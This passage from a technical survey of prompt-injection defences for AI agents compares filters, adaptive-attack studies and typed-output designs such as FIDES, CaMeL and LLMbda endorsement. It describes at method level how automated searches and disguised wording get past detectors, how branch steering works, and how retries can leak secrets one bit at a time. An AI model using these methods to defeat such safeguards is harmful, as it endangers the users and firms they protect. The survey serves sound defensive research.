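Deleting only the suspicious part of a text would avoid most of that loss. Removing every imperative sentence would delete harmless text too. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AgentDojo email that lists tasks for the week, all in the imperative. A filter has to separate commands that belong in the data from commands that someone planted there, and three systems from 2025 do this differently.

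PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model with no extra training. The software prompts the model to say whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. Because the copy may differ slightly from the original in spacing or punctuation, the software searches for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the match. Shi, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 in this role missed 0.13% of contaminated results and flagged 0.56% of clean ones, and that no attack succeeded. The agent itself also used GPT-4.1, and without the filter the same attacks had worked more than half the time. Apparently the model can follow an injection while doing another task even though it can detect one when asked to look for it.

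DataFilter is a smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained to take the user's request and the untrusted text, and to output the text without the injection. For training, they took 19,000 requests with accompanying data and inserted the instruction from one example into the data of another, at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. The model learned to return the original data. DataFilter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attacks from about 42% to 0.2% or less. Wang and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, which they reimplemented because its code was not public. It let through 11.2% of the basic attacks in another test suite, InjecAgent, despite its near-perfect score on AgentDojo.

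CommandSans deletes each token (a word or piece of a word) that it labels as part of an instruction to an AI system. Das and colleagues chose a small model that can only assign labels, so that an attacker could not command the filter. The better of two versions cut the attack success rate from 34.7% to 3.5% on GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, without reducing the number of tasks GPT-4o completed.

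These designs differ in what they guarantee about their output. CommandSans and PromptArmor only delete, so every word in the output was in the input, in the same order. They can still lose a digit or the word "not", but they cannot make up an account number. DataFilter generates its output word by word, and early versions invented endings for texts that stopped abruptly. Wang and colleagues added truncated examples to the training data to discourage this. A developer could also compare the output with the input and reject it unless it is exactly the input with passages removed. When the data is JSON, DataFilter's software parses it, filters each piece of text separately and reassembles the structure, so the result is always valid JSON.

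None of the three can guarantee that the instructions are gone, and it is not always clear which instructions should go. In the CommandSans training data, one email asks a man called John to pay money into the sender's bank account and orders John's email assistant to forward his bank statements. Only the order to the assistant is labelled, because the method deliberately ignores requests to people. But a thief could write the same request for money to exploit an assistant that makes payments. The EchoLeak email was also worded for a human reader. *PARSE* (2026) describes attacks that imitate the normal language of a profession and contain no instruction-like wording. In June 2026 its researchers knew of no test of token labelling against these attacks.

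### Attackers who adapt

Almost all of these results come from fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence. A fixed test measures the fraction of these attacks that succeed against the defended agent, but an attacker needs only one text that succeeds and can look for it outside the test set. A filter can score well on the test by recognising stock phrases, and some developers train their filters on attacks much like the ones in the test.

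In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tailored attacks to eight defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%. The broadest study is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked twelve published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

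The researchers assumed, as is usual in security research, that the attacker has plenty of computing power and may know how the defence works. Their main method against agents was an automated search. A language model proposed several wordings of the attack, the software tried them on the defended agent, and a second model rated each from 1 to 10 by how close the agent had come to obeying. The first model then revised the best attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. Against classifiers, the search also received the classifier's confidence score. In a separate competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. They could watch the agent's tool calls but did not know which defence, if any, they faced.

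The table gives results for two of the models. "Fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and "search" is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working text. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | search | tasks | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | search | tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
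| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to an injection. When the attacker knew this, the search found texts that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and the attack success rate on one model reached 95%. The Protect AI rows leave out some attacks that the detector made impossible, which may be why Protect AI's figure for GPT-5 Mini is higher than the figure with no defence.

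DataSentinel failed in another test, where the attacker had to make a model perform a different task from the one assigned. The successful texts redefined the terms of the original task, so the detector found no competing instruction. Nasr and colleagues also beat two defences that train the model itself, Meta SecAlign and StruQ. The success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The attack on StruQ worked in every case, often with text that imitated a system message in ordinary words. Deleting an application's real markers would not prevent this.

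Many of the texts that passed the classifiers looked like routine office notes, such as a new policy that required one extra step. A classifier that rejected these would also reject many real notes. The search also tried encodings, misspellings and other languages. These exploit the fact that a large model can decode text that a small classifier can't, a mismatch like the ones between SQL filters and databases.

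The percentages need some care. A rate of 90% does not mean that nine out of ten malicious emails work. It means that in nine scenarios out of ten the search found a text that worked, typically after a few dozen tries with feedback. Single attempts in the competition succeeded far less often. People who tried to get past the repeated user request on GPT-5 Mini succeeded with 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions. At 0.2%, 800 independent attempts would still have a chance of

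1 − (1 − 0.002)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

of producing at least one success. An attacker who writes to a company once, and never learns what its assistant did, is in a much weaker position than the study's search. One who can rent the same assistant and practise on it is not.

### Newer filters and newer models

DataFilter, PromptArmor and CommandSans were not among the twelve. Wang and colleagues did not test optimised attacks, and they concede that the most advanced ones can break every existing defence. Shi, Zhu and colleagues report that PromptArmor withstood adaptive attacks, but they designed those attacks themselves.

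*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested DataFilter against an attacker with far fewer advantages. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running, or whether there is one. It sees only how often its text succeeded, gets six rounds of improvement, and has to find one text that works across several user requests. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against DataFilter still rose from 12.6% with the fixed attack to 33.4%. The rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard was lower, at 4.6%.

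Ma and colleagues also tested four earlier adaptive attacks, including the trained attacker from *PISmith* (2026), with the same number of queries. The best of the four got past DataFilter 5.7% of the time. A developer who used only those attacks would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of six. So an adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, though a more useful one than a fixed test.

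Attacks on GPT-4o-mini passed PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request named the action and all the details, and 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to the content, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. In the second case, the attacker only needs to add an item to the list, and the item doesn't have to look like an instruction to an AI. Such text is ordinary data, so a filter that deleted it would be deleting what the user asked the agent to read.

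Some models now resist injection much better, even without a filter. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of Ma and colleagues' cases. In three competition challenges that Nasr and colleagues ran without a defence, between 4.4% and 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.2% to 1.4% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. For many users, this improvement may matter more than any filter they could add. It also makes fixed tests nearly useless for judging filters. Fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini in every row of the table, including the one with no defence, yet the search succeeded in three-quarters of the undefended scenarios. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) still lists human testing among the methods that have produced working injections against frontier models.

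### The case for filtering anyway

Not all real attackers are as persistent as these researchers. A Sophos practitioner writing for SC Media describes a Google study from April 2026 that found injections in public web pages, ranging from pranks and attempts to manipulate search rankings to attempted data theft. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An injection on a public page has to work on any agent that reads it, so much of this text is probably generic and easier to filter. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

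Filters also gave some protection against an attacker who adapted. In the AutoDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, compared with 33.4% with DataFilter and 28.0% with PIGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the typical number of queries needed for a first success from 13 to 46, which gives people more chances to notice the attack.

Combining filters may help, but the evidence is thin. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, an attacker who knew how one detector worked cut its detection rate from 100% to zero, while the full set of detectors still caught all 20 texts. However, the attacker had written the texts to beat only that detector, not the full set. Nasr and colleagues did get past combinations of guardrails.

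Unlike a check on tool calls, a filter can stop an injected instruction from diverting the agent from the user's task. A check can block a payment that the instruction calls for, but the agent may by then have abandoned the task. In the PromptArmor tests, deleting the injections raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 64% to as much as 76%. A filter can also catch injections that do harm without any privileged action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an order to recommend them. The model only writes a summary for its user, so there is no tool call to block, and a filter may be the only software that could catch the order.

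### "Filtered" as a trust label

Suppose the payment policy accepted any account number from text labelled "filtered". If a thief changed only the account number on an invoice, even a perfect filter would label the invoice "filtered", because it contains no injected instruction.

A filter's output also stays untrusted under the rule for combining labels. Changing its label to trusted would mean claiming that the sender can no longer influence the payment, which no experiment described here supports. A policy could instead record narrower facts, each with the name and version of the transform that established it. For example, it could record that a string contains no invisible characters, which is true of every string that has passed Zscaler's first stage and is a sensible requirement for the payment's memo. Recording that a string contains no injected instructions would be a prediction, with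 an error rate that depends on who is attacking.

A policy can still use predictions if they only ever take permission away:

allow(call) = gate(call) ∧ ¬flagged(*x*).

Here *x* is the text the agent has read, and gate(call) depends only on labels and on transforms with a definite guarantee. Under this rule, if the classifier misses an attack, that mistake cannot let through a payment that the gate would have refused. However, anyone who can add suspicious wording to a genuine invoice can delay its payment, so the firm needs a person to review flagged emails.

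The agent still has to take the invoice amount from the email, and filtering out instructions cannot make that amount acceptable to the policy. The policy has to set a requirement for the value itself, for instance that it is a positive number with two decimal places. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) moves towards this by having a model extract only the data the agent needs, in a preset format.

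## Reducing untrusted text to a restricted type

To pay an invoice, an assistant needs an amount from the supplier's email, but it may not need any of the email's sentences. A developer can use a transform that extracts only the values the task requires, rather than trying to clean the text. Each value is a yes or no, a number, a date or one option from a fixed list, so it is too narrow to hold an instruction. The model that calls tools receives these values but never the email's text.

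### Two models with different powers

Reducing untrusted text to a restricted type builds on the *dual-LLM pattern*, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A *privileged model* plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text but has no tools. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes Willison's version, in which the quarantined model's answers go into *opaque variables*. The privileged model can pass these variables to a tool or have them shown to the user, but cannot read them. This is enough to summarise an email safely, because only the user needs to read the summary.

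*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* confirms in a formal model that an injection can't add a tool call to a plan of this kind. It can still corrupt the values the plan uses. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email, and an injected instruction makes it quote notes that it would otherwise have left out. The plan then sends the reply, as it would have done without the injection.

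Opaque variables also don't help when the next step depends on the content of the text. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs bugs reported by outsiders. If the privileged model gets no information from the report, it has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files to repair. Later designs therefore let the quarantined model answer the privileged model directly, if the answer is of a restricted type.

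### Enforcing the type

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker whose text enters a model's context can make that model output anything. Under this assumption, ordinary code has to enforce the restricted type, because an injected instruction could override an instruction to answer only "true" or "false".

*Constrained decoding* does so while the model writes. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The software rules out every token that could not continue a valid answer and picks from the rest. If the schema (the description of the permitted output) specifies a boolean, only "true" and "false" remain, so an email cannot make the model produce a sentence, though it can still influence which of the two values the model produces.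 Most model providers offer this feature as "structured outputs".

The alternative is to let the model write freely, then parse its answer and reject anything that does not fit the declared type. Nikolić and colleagues require every answer to pass such a parser. The error message should be fixed text, because quoting the rejected answer would pass the attacker's words to the privileged model.

A schema also needs a value for "no answer". If it permits only a number, a model asked to extract an amount from an email that contains none has to make one up. *SPA* (2026) instructs its quarantined model to return an explicit failure value wherever the schema provides one.

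### Hidden variables and typed labels in FIDES

Costa and colleagues built the agent system FIDES on the integrity labels described earlier. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with that of the conversation history. If adding a part would make the history less trusted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner (the privileged model) only the variable's name. Trusted parts stay visible. When the planner uses the name in a later tool call, FIDES fills in the stored value and its original label.

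This solves the earlier problem of sending three emails to a named person on Slack. The planner can write `send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)` without reading the emails, so the decision to send and the recipient keep the label T, and only the message body has the label U.

Some tasks depend on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues consider a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The planner proceeds as follows:

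1. It calls `read_emails`, and the software hides the result in a variable.
2. It calls `query_llm` with a question, the variable's name and the output type `bool`. A quarantined model answers, and the software stores the answer in a second variable.
3. It calls `inspect` on the second variable, which reveals the boolean.
4. If the boolean is true, it calls `query_llm` again to extract the details of the event into a third variable.
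5. It passes the third variable, unread, to `set_event`.

The planner has read a single boolean. But the boolean came from untrusted emails, so under the original rule the history would now have the label U and the software would refuse the call to `set_event`. FIDES can make an exception because its labels can include a type. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from bool through enum (a choice from a fixed list) to string. A label is a pair of a trust level ℓ and a type μ, and labels combine part by part:

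(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

The answer in step 3 has the label (U, bool). A policy can accept that label for a consequential action while refusing (U, string). Costa and colleagues did not test constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so their results give little evidence about how safe this exception is.

### Designing the answers for a task

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that use *type-directed privilege separation*, which restricts the quarantined model's answers to integers, decimal numbers, booleans and choices from a list that the developer has checked. The model may combine these into records and short lists.

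In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 for relevance and, separately, for how strongly it supports the product. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. If there are many honest reviews, one hostile review can barely move either median. The agent would lose this protection if it used each review's scores individually.

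The calendar agent receives suggested meeting times as choices from predefined slots, while the meeting description stays in an opaque variable. For the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reduces each report to a category, an estimated repair size and a list of suspicious code locations, each given as a file number and two line numbers. Another model uses this information to write three repair plans in ordinary language. A judge that has read the original report picks one and returns only its number.

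| Agent | Model | Tasks completed: unprotected | with restricted types | Attacks successful: unprotected | with restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Scores and time slots apparently contain most of the information the first two tasks need. Bug reports often depend on an explanation in prose, and the agent made about a third fewer successful repairs without it. The bug-fixing schema also took considerable trial and error to design.

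The attacks in these tests were fixed texts, which matters less than it would in a test of a filter, because a cleverer wording would not have reached the privileged model either. An adaptive attacker would instead try to falsify the answers, for example by getting working code reported as faulty. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this.

Nikolić and colleagues avoid having to design a schema in advance. Their agent browses web pages on which the software has replaced untrusted passages with placeholders. It can ask the quarantined model any question about a placeholder, and it chooses the type of the answer when it asks. On a set of tasks in GitLab, a platform for software projects, the agent completed nearly as many as an unprotected one. It matched the unprotected agent when it could also request text, which a user had to approve first.

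### The capacity bound

Suppose that an answer must be one of *n* values. However long and cunning the email is, its sender can at most determine which of the *n* values comes back. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the general result from information theory: a channel without noise carries at most log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of outputs it can produce. If there are *k* answers, there are at most *nᵏ* possible sequences of answers, which carry at most

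log₂(*nᵏ*) = *k* log₂ *n* bits.

This also holds if the planner chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, because each answer multiplies the number of possible exchanges by at most *n*.

One choice among 8 options therefore carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and 20 such choices carry 60. To spell a word from an alphabet of 26 letters takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per letter, so 60 bits are enough for 12 letters. The same calculation for some other types shows how much they differ:

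| Type | Possible values | Bits | Letters it could spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Date within one year | 365 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Amount from 0.00 to 99,999.99 | 10,000,000 | 23.3 | 4 |
| 64-bit integer | 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 13 |

A failure value counts as one of the *n* possible values, so a boolean that can also fail carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A list's length also carries information if the quarantined model determines that length.

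A numeric type is narrow only if the schema limits its range. An integer with unlimited digits can encode text of any length, at two digits per letter. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot express a command, which is true as long as the privileged model does not decode it. Large models can decode simple ciphers, so restricting the number to a range such as 0 to 10 is safer than relying on the model not to decode it.

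With the range fixed, the guarantee is stronger than anything a filter offers. Write *q*(*x*) for the answers that the quarantined model gives about email *x*, and suppose that they are all the privileged model learns about it. Then for any two emails with *q*(*x*) = *q*(*x′*) and every action *a*,

P(*a* | *C*[*q*(*x*)]) = P(*a* | *C*[*q*(*x′*)]).

The equation for filters had to hold for every pair of emails. The version for a restricted type needs no assumption about how either model behaves. If the only answer is a boolean, every possible email falls into one of two groups, and all emails in a group have the same effect on the agent's choice of action. Searching through 800 wordings can at most flip the answer.

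### Free text inside a schema

The capacity of a record is the sum of the capacities of its fields, so a single free-text field removes the bound for the whole record. In the meeting example, the event details might consist of a date, a time and a title. Constrained decoding ensures a valid record with these three fields, but the title can contain any sentence, including an injected instruction.

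FIDES can handle this by giving the title the type string and keeping it in a variable. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product description, the review may supply only the text that the agent types. The agent chooses the action and the field before it retrieves the review. This protects the current task, but if another model later reads the product description, it will receive the customer's words as untrusted text again.

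Untrusted text can also reach the privileged model through the options of a multiple-choice question. Suppose the privileged model asks which of ten emails is the invoice. An answer given as a position from 1 to 10 carries 3.3 bits, but an answer given as a subject line makes the model read whatever the sender wrote there. The developer or the privileged model therefore has to write the options without using untrusted text.

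Package names, web addresses and file paths each have a fixed grammar, but they can still contain instructions written as words joined by hyphens. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) gives the example of a package name that contains a recommendation for the package and an instruction about where to send data. The paper's system, SA-CUA, accepts these string types but hides each value from the planner until an independent check has confirmed it.

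### Bounded values that add up

Answers that are harmless individually can also spell out text when combined, even if no attacker arranges it. A planner that needs a supplier's name may ask for the first letter, then the second, and so on, if the software does not accept strings. Each answer is a choice among 26 options, and each request is valid by itself.

The type labels in FIDES would not show this. The rule for combining labels gives bool ⊔ bool = bool, so the history has the same label after sixty boolean answers as after one. After sixty answers, the claim that untrusted data has only one bit of influence is wrong by a factor of sixty. A policy that relies on small types must also count the answers or limit their number. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason.

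Single bits can add up quickly, as shown by a case in which secrets leak out rather than untrusted text getting in. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines CaMeL, a dual-model system whose privileged model writes a program to carry out the task. Whether CaMeL's policy blocked a run could depend on one bit of a secret. A single one-bit leak would have been tolerable, but the software retried blocked runs in a loop outside the part that tracked data. An attacker could use repeated attempts to extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

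SA-CUA forbids such combinations on a single screen. The system blacks out everything in a screenshot that strangers could have influenced, except text too limited to carry an instruction. An element qualifies for this exception only if all its text matches one of 24 patterns, for things such as prices, dates, file sizes and ratings. The patterns allow letters only in fixed keywords. They also reject characters outside the basic Latin set, apart from certain currency signs, so an attacker cannot use lookalike letters from another alphabet.

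The exception does not apply if other elements in the same row or column would also become visible, because neighbouring cells could form a message. The drawback is that a table with a column of invoice amounts stays blacked out. Seip and colleagues labelled 8,515 untrusted elements in 160 screen captures and classed 2,048 of them as too limited to carry an injection. Combined with their hand-made trust labels, the rule revealed 59% of these 2,048 elements and no free text. The check compares only elements that are on the screen together, so values on successive screens could still combine into a message, although numbers and a few keywords leave little to build a sentence from.

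### What a single bit can decide

The capacity bound limits how many different answers the sender can cause, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true or that acting on it is harmless. In the payment example, a false amount can be well-formed, just as a thief's account number can, since 9,400.00 is as valid as 940.00. If the firm pays as soon as the quarantined model reports that the goods have arrived, an email that leads the model to answer "true" too early releases the money with one false bit.

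A better choice of type can remove some of these errors. The quarantined model could pick the supplier from a list of the firm's eight suppliers instead of extracting an account number, and the software could take the account from the firm's own records. The thief's account would then not be a possible answer. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* shows that in AgentDojo's banking tasks, such a list stops every payment to an unlisted account but not a second payment to a company on the list.

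Costa and colleagues defend their exception for small types by arguing that it limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit, and that a boolean is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. This is convincing for injected instructions, because nobody can write an instruction in one bit. But Seip and colleagues object that a single bit can be enough to send the privileged model down the path an attacker wants. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*. In its attacks, a malicious page leads the quarantined model to return data that selects the attacker's preferred path through a legitimate plan. This also happened, though rarely, when Seip and colleagues switched off SA-CUA's checks and showed the planner typed answers directly. Of the attacks that substituted a false value, 3.8% succeeded.

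The two sides are measuring different things. Let plan(*v*) be what the agent does after receiving answer *v*. The worst an attacker can cause is

max over *v* of harm(plan(*v*)),

and the number of bits does not appear in this expression. A 10-bit answer that selects one of 1,024 background colours is harmless, while a 1-bit answer can release a payment of any size. The objection therefore succeeds against any policy that accepts a value only because its type is small.

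SA-CUA itself is partly open to the objection. It does not allow boolean answers because they are hard to verify, but its capacity rule lets prices and ratings that strangers may have set reach the planner. A false rating can determine which product the planner buys even though it contains no instruction.

Small types are useful to a policy because a person can examine every outcome. For a single yes-or-no question, a developer can check whether the firm could accept each branch if the sender had chosen it. With 60 bits, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible sequences of answers, too many to review individually. Secure-CUA makes such a review easier in principle, because its privileged model must write down the questions and the permitted uses of the answers before the agent retrieves any untrusted content.

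A review before the run does not help someone who investigates a payment afterwards. Garby and colleagues point out that when a policy lets a value through because of its type, nobody can tell from the run whether this was the harmless exception the designers intended or a leak. They propose making every change of trust label an explicit step in the agent's program, where an auditor can find it.

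## Declared transforms and the change of trust label

Garby and colleagues propose making a change of trust label an explicit step, which requires a designer to separate it from cleaning a value. Suppose a supplier's email contains the line "Total due: £1,250.00" and code converts this to 1250.00. The value has changed, but its label is still U because the number came from an email that an outsider wrote. If the firm's software then relabels 1250.00 as T, the number stays the same, but every later check will treat it as if the employee had typed it.

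This relabelling is *endorsement*, the deliberate change of a value's integrity label from untrusted to trusted. A *declared transform* is a named, trusted procedure allowed to endorse its output for a stated purpose. The system records each use, and the policy for a sink lists the declared transforms it accepts for each argument. Other code may convert, shorten or escape a value, but the result keeps the label of its input.

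Some commercial products transform values without endorsing them. Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* describes a gateway between agents and MCP servers. Before the model sees a tool's result, the gateway can mask a field, delete it, replace it with a SHA-256 digest (a fixed-length fingerprint) or rewrite it with a pattern. These transforms keep confidential data from the model, but an email with its phone numbers masked can still contain a false amount or an injected instruction. The documentation describes no trust label that a later tool could require.

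The gateway can also limit arguments, for instance by refusing any payment above 5,000. Such a limit depends on the tool, the caller and the value, so it treats an amount from an email like one from the employee. The lack of a trust label matters when a rule fails to apply. If a server renames a field, a masking rule created in Redpanda's visual editor no longer matches it, and by default the field reaches the agent unchanged. A stricter setting blocks the call instead. If the sink required a declared transform, it would refuse the unprocessed value for lacking the required record.

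### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

The idea of a certified procedure comes from accounting. In 1987, Clark and Wilson argued that a lattice of labels like Biba's is not enough to describe integrity in business data processing. A firm's ledger is reliable because only certain procedures may change it, not because everyone who supplies its information is trustworthy.

In the Clark-Wilson model, only a *transformation procedure* may change protected data, such as account balances, which are called *constrained data items*. Someone must certify that each procedure keeps the data in a valid state. The software then enforces a list of which procedures may change which items, and which users may run them.

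Input from outside, such as the figures a clerk types, is unconstrained. A procedure that accepts it must either turn it into a valid constrained item or reject it. Such a procedure is close to a declared transform, and the requirement applies to every possible input, like the parse-tree condition for SQL. The model also separates duties by barring the person who certifies a procedure from running it.

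The software can enforce the list, but it can't check whether the certification was correct. Certification remained a research topic after 1987. The proceedings of a follow-up workshop, published by the US standards institute NIST, include work in progress by Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker on certifying transformation procedures.

### Perl's taint mode

The programming language Perl lets ordinary programmers endorse data without any certification. In taint mode, Perl marks data from outside the program as tainted and stops the program before such data reaches an unsafe operation, such as a shell command. The programmer can clear the mark by matching the value against a pattern and extracting the part that matched.

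Perldoc's *perlsec*, the official manual page, gives an example that accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots:

`if ($data =~ /^([-\@\w.]+)$/) { $data = $1; }`

The extracted text `$1` is untainted. The pattern `/.+/`, which matches any text on a line, would also clear the taint. The manual warns that this would be insecure, "but Perl doesn't check for that". According to MKS Software's copy of the manual, *perlsec*, using a value as a key in a hash (Perl's lookup table) also clears its taint, without any check.

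Once a value is labelled "untainted", Perl accepts it for every receiver, even if the programmer checked it for only one. This is a problem even with the recommended pattern, which excludes the characters that a shell treats specially but allows a leading hyphen and two dots. A value that matches the pattern therefore suits a shell command but may still be unsafe as a program's argument or a file path.

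Perl also makes an exception, described in Ubuntu's *perlsec*, for expressions that use a tainted value to choose between two fixed strings. The result is untainted because neither string came from outside. In the payment example, an email could determine which of two suppliers the firm pays, and the chosen name would not be marked as tainted.

### Trusted Types

Web browsers later tied the trusted label to a particular kind of sink. Trusted Types, which Chrome introduced in 2020, helps prevent web pages from inserting an attacker's text as HTML or script. When a site turns on enforcement, the browser no longer accepts ordinary strings at the sinks that Trusted Types covers and instead requires an object of the right type: `TrustedHTML` for markup, `TrustedScript` for code and `TrustedScriptURL` for the address of a script.

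Page code can create these objects only through a policy, a named set of functions that the developer registers with the browser. For example, a policy's HTML function might pass its input through a sanitiser. The site can also send the browser a list of permitted policy names, so that a script cannot register a policy under any other name. A reviewer can concentrate on a few functions instead of checking every line that writes to the page.

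The browser checks which policy made the object, but not what the policy's function did to the input. A policy that returns its input unchanged still produces `TrustedHTML`, just as a Perl pattern that matches everything still clears taint. The label's scope is narrower than in Perl, because a browser will not accept approved HTML as a script address. But the browser accepts the same object at every HTML sink on the page, so the label doesn't specify the sink for which the HTML was approved.

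### The endorse rule in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues give endorsement an exact definition in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. A label in LLMbda is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The empty set { } means trusted and public. The instruction `endorse` takes a target label and a value *v*, and its result follows three equations:

value(result) = *v*

integrity(result) = integrity(control) ⊔ integrity(target)

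secrecy(result) = secrecy(control) ⊔ secrecy(*v*)

Here "control" is the label of the data that determined whether the program reached this instruction. The first equation means that endorsement never cleans the data, so any conversion or check has to happen in other code.

The secrecy of the result depends on *v* and not on the target, so endorsing a secret password with the target { } gives a trusted password that is still secret. Without this restriction, a program could publish a secret by claiming to endorse it.

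The integrity equation accounts for untrusted data's influence on which instructions run, which Perl ignores. If an untrusted email determines whether the program reaches the endorsement instruction, the control label contains U, so the result does too and the endorsement has no effect. This matters because LLMbda lets a model write code that the program then runs. Code that a model writes after reading an untrusted email runs under the label U, so an attacker cannot use it to endorse their own data.

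In the worked example, an assistant answers an email and uses the email's category as the subject of its reply. The program has a quarantined model choose one of a fixed set of tags in a separate, empty conversation. The answer has the label {U} because it came from the email. The tool `send_email` accepts only a trusted subject and body, so it would reject the reply. The program therefore restricts the answer to the fixed set and endorses it. In the sample run, it queued a message with the subject "general" and the body "Acknowledged."

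The sender of the original email could have changed the subject to another tag, which gives them at most log₂ *n* bits of influence when there are *n* tags. This limit comes from restricting the answer to the set of tags. If a programmer deleted that restriction but kept the endorsement, the program would still run, and `send_email` would accept any text as a trusted subject.

Garby and colleagues therefore describe a wrapper that combines the check with the endorsement. The obvious way to write it does not work:

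`if v is in the list then endorse v else v`

The condition reads the untrusted value, so the instruction after "then" runs under untrusted control and has no effect. The wrapper therefore has to endorse a copy of the value first, then compare that copy with the list. If the copy is on the list, the wrapper returns it. Otherwise it returns the original, which is still untrusted, and any sink that requires trusted data will reject it. Until the comparison is done, the copy is labelled trusted but unchecked, so the wrapper must not let any other code use it.

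A chain of endorsements can also defeat the control rule. If a program endorses the text of an email and then asks a model to write code from it, the code runs under trusted control, and any endorsements in that code take effect. Another wrapper prevents this by permanently marking every value it endorses and rejecting any value already marked. Sinks then need a rule for whether they accept marked values. For both wrappers, the developer removes the plain `endorse` instruction from the code that models may write. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal guarantee for either wrapper.

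### What the theorem covers

Garby and colleagues prove *noninterference* for both parts of the label in programs that never endorse anything. Untrusted inputs cannot affect results labelled trusted, and secret inputs cannot affect results labelled public, except that either kind of input may affect whether the program finishes. Endorsing a value intentionally weakens the protection against untrusted inputs.

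Under the *insulated* noninterference theorem, secrets stay protected whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. If two runs of a program start with the same public data and differ only in their secrets, each public result is equally likely in both, except for differences attributable to runs that never finish. The proof covers programs that generate and run their own code, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it.

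Unfinished runs can also make the public results differ between two secrets, but by no more than the average of the two secrets' rates of unfinished runs. The difference is measured as half the sum of the gaps in probability over all public results. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with the other, the difference that unfinished runs cause is at most 3%.

The theorem doesn't guarantee integrity once a program endorses data. An assistant that endorsed every email in full would satisfy the theorem and still pay whatever account a thief named. The theorem is valuable because it ensures that a mistaken endorsement can't also expose secrets through public results, but it doesn't show that any particular endorsement is justified.

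### Releases for a single argument

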